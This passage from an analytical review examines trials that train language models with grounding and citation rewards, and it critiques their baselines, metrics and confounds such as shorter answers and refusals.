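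Two later trials gave the model fixed documents. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models to answer questions about long web pages, among other tasks. An answer earned 1 point if the judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated every claim as supported, and 0 otherwise. Bad formatting and thin content could each lower the score by up to 0.2 points. Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, split the work among three agents that plan the query, select passages and write the answer. All three agents shared one reward, calculated as word overlap with the reference answer minus a penalty from a "critic", a small network that uses the model's internal activity to estimate the risk that the answer is false.

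The other three trials trained search agents. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, used puzzle-like questions that combine many conditions. Their method, C-GRPO, gives a correct answer a higher reward when the pages it cites support more of those conditions. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained an agent that lists its evidence before answering a medical question. The agent gets credit for a correct answer only if every listed claim cites a retrieved text that an entailment model classifies as supporting it.

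*Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained two classifiers on the model's internal activations. One predicts whether the model could have answered without searching, and the other predicts whether deleting the retrieved text would change its answer. The reward for a correct answer after a search is highest when the model needed the retrieved text and its answer depended on it.

| Trial | Reward | Models | Test | Effect | Still unexplained |
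|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* | Fine-grained citation rewards | LLaMA-2 | Citation scores, including on ExpertQA | Recall and precision rose | Whether unsupported claims became rarer |
| Wang and colleagues | All claims supported | MiMo-7B, Qwen3-4B | FACTS Grounding | Unsupported claims: 14.8% → 6.0% and 16.4% → 6.9% | Shorter answers; same judge as the reward |
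| Zhang and colleagues, C-GRPO | Conditions supported by cited pages | Qwen3, 4B and 30B | Part of BrowseComp (30B) | Unsupported share of stated conditions: 29% → 20% | Claims about anything else |
| Chen and colleagues, MedAgent-R1 | Correctness, only if evidence is supported | Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | 800 medical questions | Uncited or unsupported claims: 31.8% → 4.7% (7B) | Better citing and searching |
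| Cheng and colleagues, Search-G1 | Dependence on needed evidence | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | Human audit (3B) | Correct searched answers without support: 17.2% → 5.0% | Wrong answers; answers from memory |
| Jia and colleagues | Word overlap minus the critic's penalty | Qwen3-8B, Llama3-8B, Llama2-13B | RAGTruth questions | Answers with an unsupported claim: down 10.7, 5.6 and 3.3 points | The critic's own effect |

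The next table applies the checklist to the tests of support in the five later trials. "No" includes anything the researchers don't report.

| | Wang | C-GRPO | MedAgent-R1 | Search-G1 | Jia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched model without the reward | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for hallucination |
| Held-out checker | No | No | Yes | People judged instead | Yes |
| Human labels for both models | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
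| Refusals | On another test | No | No | No | No |
| Claims per answer | Yes | No | No | Short answers only | No |
| Copying | No | No | Word overlap | Short answers only | No |
| Unseen dataset | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Several training runs | No | No | Three | Four for main results | No |

### Choosing the baseline

MedAgent-R1's headline figure is a fall in "fabrication" from 31.8% to 4.7% of claims. The 31.8% comes from a model that had been through reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers alone. Chen and colleagues also tested several other versions built on the same 7-billion-parameter model:

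| Version | Accuracy | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with ordinary retrieval | 59.4% | 17.7% |
| Supervised training on example searches | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then reinforcement learning for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Full reward without its grounding parts | 74.8% | 28.5% |
| Full reward, but correct answers always earn credit | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |

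The headline 27.1-point reduction in fabrication rate compares the full reward with a reward for correct answers only. Relative to the supervised model, the full reward lowered the rate by 11.8 points, and rewarding only correct answers raised it by 15.3 points. More than half of the headline reduction therefore comes from avoiding that increase.

The best estimate of the grounding reward's own effect is 23.8 points, the difference between 28.5% and 4.7%. Both models were also rewarded for relevant searches and for searching less often, so only the grounding parts of their rewards differ. This figure is the relevant one for a developer who already plans to use reinforcement learning, while the 11.8-point figure is relevant to deciding whether to replace a supervised model.

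C-GRPO's results follow the same pattern. On BrowseComp questions that all the agents solved, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, only for correct answers, addressed an average of 7.5 conditions per question. Its cited pages supported 5.3 of them, leaving 29% unsupported. The unsupported share was 20% for the agent trained with the citation reward and 23% for the supervised model that both agents started from. With the citation reward, the share was therefore about ten points lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only three points lower than for the supervised model.

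These counts cover only conditions taken from the question, so an agent could add any number of unsupported details without changing the counts. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge by hand on 10 answers and found it 95.1% accurate at judging support. But all 10 came from the supervised model, so the check can't show whether the judge became easier to fool during reinforcement learning.

### Checking what the rates count

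MedAgent-R1's fabrication rate counts every claim without a citation as fabricated, even if the agent retrieved a text that supports it. The share of claims with a citation ranged from 72% to 98% across the models tested. A model that cited sources for only 72% of its claims would have a fabrication rate of at least 28%, even if its sources supported everything it wrote. Chen and colleagues don't give each model's citation rate, so the reported drop in fabrication could partly come from citing sources for more claims.

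The paper's example about diabetes treatment suggests that better searching also contributed. The agent trained only for correct answers searched once and listed three claims, two without citations. One of the uncited claims was that a drug cut major heart events by 38%, though the trial found 14%. The fully trained agent covered the same three topics, but it searched three times, cited a source for each claim and correctly gave 38% as the fall in cardiovascular deaths. Separating these effects would require checking the uncited claims against everything each agent retrieved, then running the two-by-two test of writers and passages described earlier.

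Missing citations are probably not the whole explanation. Two physicians checked 300 cited claims and found that 29.9% of those from the agent trained only for correct answers were unsupported, compared with 5.2% of those from the fully trained agent. The sample deliberately included extra claims that the automatic judge had rejected, so neither figure estimates an overall rate. The physicians agreed with the judge on 91.3% of the claims.

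Other results make several shortcuts unlikely:

- The agent did not achieve the lower rate by refusing most questions, because its accuracy stayed at 75%.
- It did not leave out most of the useful evidence. Its claims had an F1 score of 82.6 against lists that physicians had written, which is possible only if it covered at least 70% of the listed evidence.
- Its sentences were not vaguer. They named 2.3 medical entities on average, compared with 2.1 for the agent trained only for correct answers.
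- It copied somewhat more. A measure of word overlap with the sources rose from 0.31 for the supervised model to 0.34, which is too small a change to suggest wholesale copying.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the retrieved texts with irrelevant ones. The agent trained only for correct answers still got 69.4% of 800 questions right, while the fully trained agent got 58.5%. This is good evidence that the fully trained agent relied more on what it retrieved. Chen and colleagues instead emphasise the drops from normal accuracy, which were 5.2 and 16.6 points. These drops are less reliable because the normal accuracy figures match the averages for the full benchmarks, not a score on the same 800 questions.

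Search-G1's human audit covered only correct answers given after a search, 180 from each method. Annotators found no support for 17.2% of Search-R1's answers and 5.0% of Search-G1's. Without the reward for depending on evidence, Search-G1's figure was 18.3%. In this matched comparison, the rate was 13.3 points lower with the reward, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

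The audit left out incorrect answers and answers given without searching. A second test covered both, using the same 600 questions from Natural Questions for every method:

| Outcome | Search-R1 | Search-G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without searching | 9% | 12% |
| Correct after searching, fully or partly supported | 22% | 28% |
| Correct after searching, unsupported | 6% | 3% |
| Incorrect | 63% | 57% |

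Search-G1 halved the share of correct answers that were unsupported after a search. But adding the answers given without a search, which have no retrieved passage to support them, brings the total to 15% for both agents. Cheng and colleagues would not count answering without a search as a failure, since their reward encourages direct answers when the model doesn't need to search. For a reader who wants to check the source, though, the total is unchanged. Nobody checked the support for the incorrect answers, which make up more than half of each agent's answers.

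In the trial by Wang and colleagues, the main alternative explanation is length. MiMo-7B's answers on FACTS Grounding went from 14.2 claims to 5.4, while the unsupported share fell from 14.8% to 6.0%. Multiplying these gives 2.10 unsupported claims per answer before training and 0.32 afterwards, a fall of 85%. Using the decomposition from the section on outcomes,

$$\frac{0.32}{2.10} \approx \frac{5.4}{14.2} \times \frac{6.0}{14.8} \approx 0.38 \times 0.41$$

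Shorter answers alone would have cut unsupported claims by 62%. Supported claims also fell, from 12.1 to 5.1 per answer. The same judge supplied both the reward and these scores, so even the fall in the unsupported share may be overstated. The whole-answer score rose from 35.0% to 79.4%, but it counted an answer with no claims as fully correct.

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent the shortening by rewarding answers that contained as many claims as the base model's. The answers got longer, but this version was the least accurate of the three they compared on all three long-answer tests. They also found that refusals depended on the prompt. When half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" and the test prompts did not, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions.

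### A worked case from RAGTruth

Jia and colleagues compared their system with MMOA-RAG, an earlier three-agent system rewarded for matching reference answers. With Qwen3-8B, 31.98% of MMOA-RAG's answers contained an unsupported claim, compared with 21.24% of the new system's. This 10.74-point improvement was the largest of their three. The others were 5.62 points with Llama3-8B and 3.34 with Llama2-13B.

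Their data exclude better retrieval as an explanation, because every system started from the same passages. The new system also did not simply learn to please its judge, since GPT-4o-mini scored the answers and played no part in the reward. Nor did the answers become empty, because their F1 score against the reference answers rose from 46.3 to 47.9. At least four explanations remain open:

- The two systems may differ in more than the critic. When the researchers removed it, their system's F1 score was 44.4, below MMOA-RAG's 46.3. MMOA-RAG therefore can't stand in for the new system without its critic.
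- The new system may write shorter answers. Its prompt asks for brief ones, and the paper doesn't report lengths. The critic's risk score had a correlation of only −0.11 with length, so the critic didn't strongly favour short answers, but the rest of the training could still have produced them.
- Refusals may have become more common. One published example suggests otherwise. The selected passages didn't give a cause of death, the model answered "not mentioned", and the critic penalised it. That would discourage justified refusals, but one example can't establish the overall rate.
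- Some of the improvement may be due to chance, because the paper gives only one result for each model and no margins of error.

In a control experiment, the researchers shuffled the critic's scores among the answers in each training batch, so that each penalty was unrelated to the answer that received it. Recall was 5.6 points lower and F1 was 1.8 points higher than in training without a critic. Uninformative penalties should not teach the model anything useful, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

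The smallest improvement, from 31.03% to 27.69%, is the most doubtful. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 2,900 independent answers from each system, compared with about 260 for the largest improvement. The paper doesn't report how many answers were scored. A second judge, Qwen2.5-7B, put the Llama2-13B system's rate at 24.12% instead of 27.69%, a difference larger than the claimed improvement. The second judge didn't score MMOA-RAG, so its results can't confirm any of the three improvements.

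The critic also may not detect unsupported claims. It was trained on true and false answers from TruthfulQA, with no passages to compare them with, and its AUROC on similar pairs was 0.76. Jia and colleagues trained a separate critic on RAGTruth's labels, with an AUROC of 0.74, but didn't use it in the reward. The penalty is also small, subtracting at most 0.08, which the model could offset by raising its F1 score by eight points.

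The researchers could settle how much the critic contributes by measuring the share of answers with an unsupported claim when the system trains without it. They have already trained that version, so they would only need GPT-4o-mini to score its answers. A rate near 32% would mean that the critic accounts for almost all of the 10.74-point difference, while a rate near 21% would mean that the rest of the system does. Scoring the version with shuffled penalties would help show how much of the difference is noise, and counting the claims in all these answers would show how much comes from the answers being shorter.

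### Evidence from commercial products

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports the first preregistered test of commercial AI tools for legal research. Some providers had advertised retrieval as "eliminating" hallucinations or guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. The test covered LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. If errors were independent, a lawyer asking five questions would have a 61% to 86% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer.

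The legal research tools that Magesh et al. tested hallucinated less than GPT-4, but this doesn't show that grounding training helped. Retrieving legal documents could explain the difference, as could different models or prompts. Magesh et al. note that the products are hard to assess because they are closed.

The 17–33% range is a rate per answer, so it also isn't comparable with a rate per claim. Rates per claim can be far lower, as in Das and colleagues' newer tests of legal systems.

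Newer general-purpose models still make many unsupported claims, as the *AgenticFinBench* and HalluHard results show. Those results help a buyer estimate how much checking a product needs, but they don't isolate the effect of a grounding reward, because they compare complete models, or one model with and without search.

A company could isolate the effect of a grounding reward by reporting, in its system card, results for two versions of one model that were trained identically except for that reward and tested on the same documents. It would also need to report the answer rate and number of claims for both versions. Comparing a new release with its predecessor, as was done with the two Gemini models on FACTS Grounding, doesn't isolate the effect.

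If training two full-size models costs too much, a company could run the comparison on a smaller model from the same family. MedAgent-R1 gives limited support for this. Its fabrication rates changed little between 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, from 4.7% to 4.3% with the full reward and from 31.8% to 30.5% with the reward for correct answers alone. But Chen and colleagues tested nothing larger, so the company would still need to check that the result holds for the size of model it sells.
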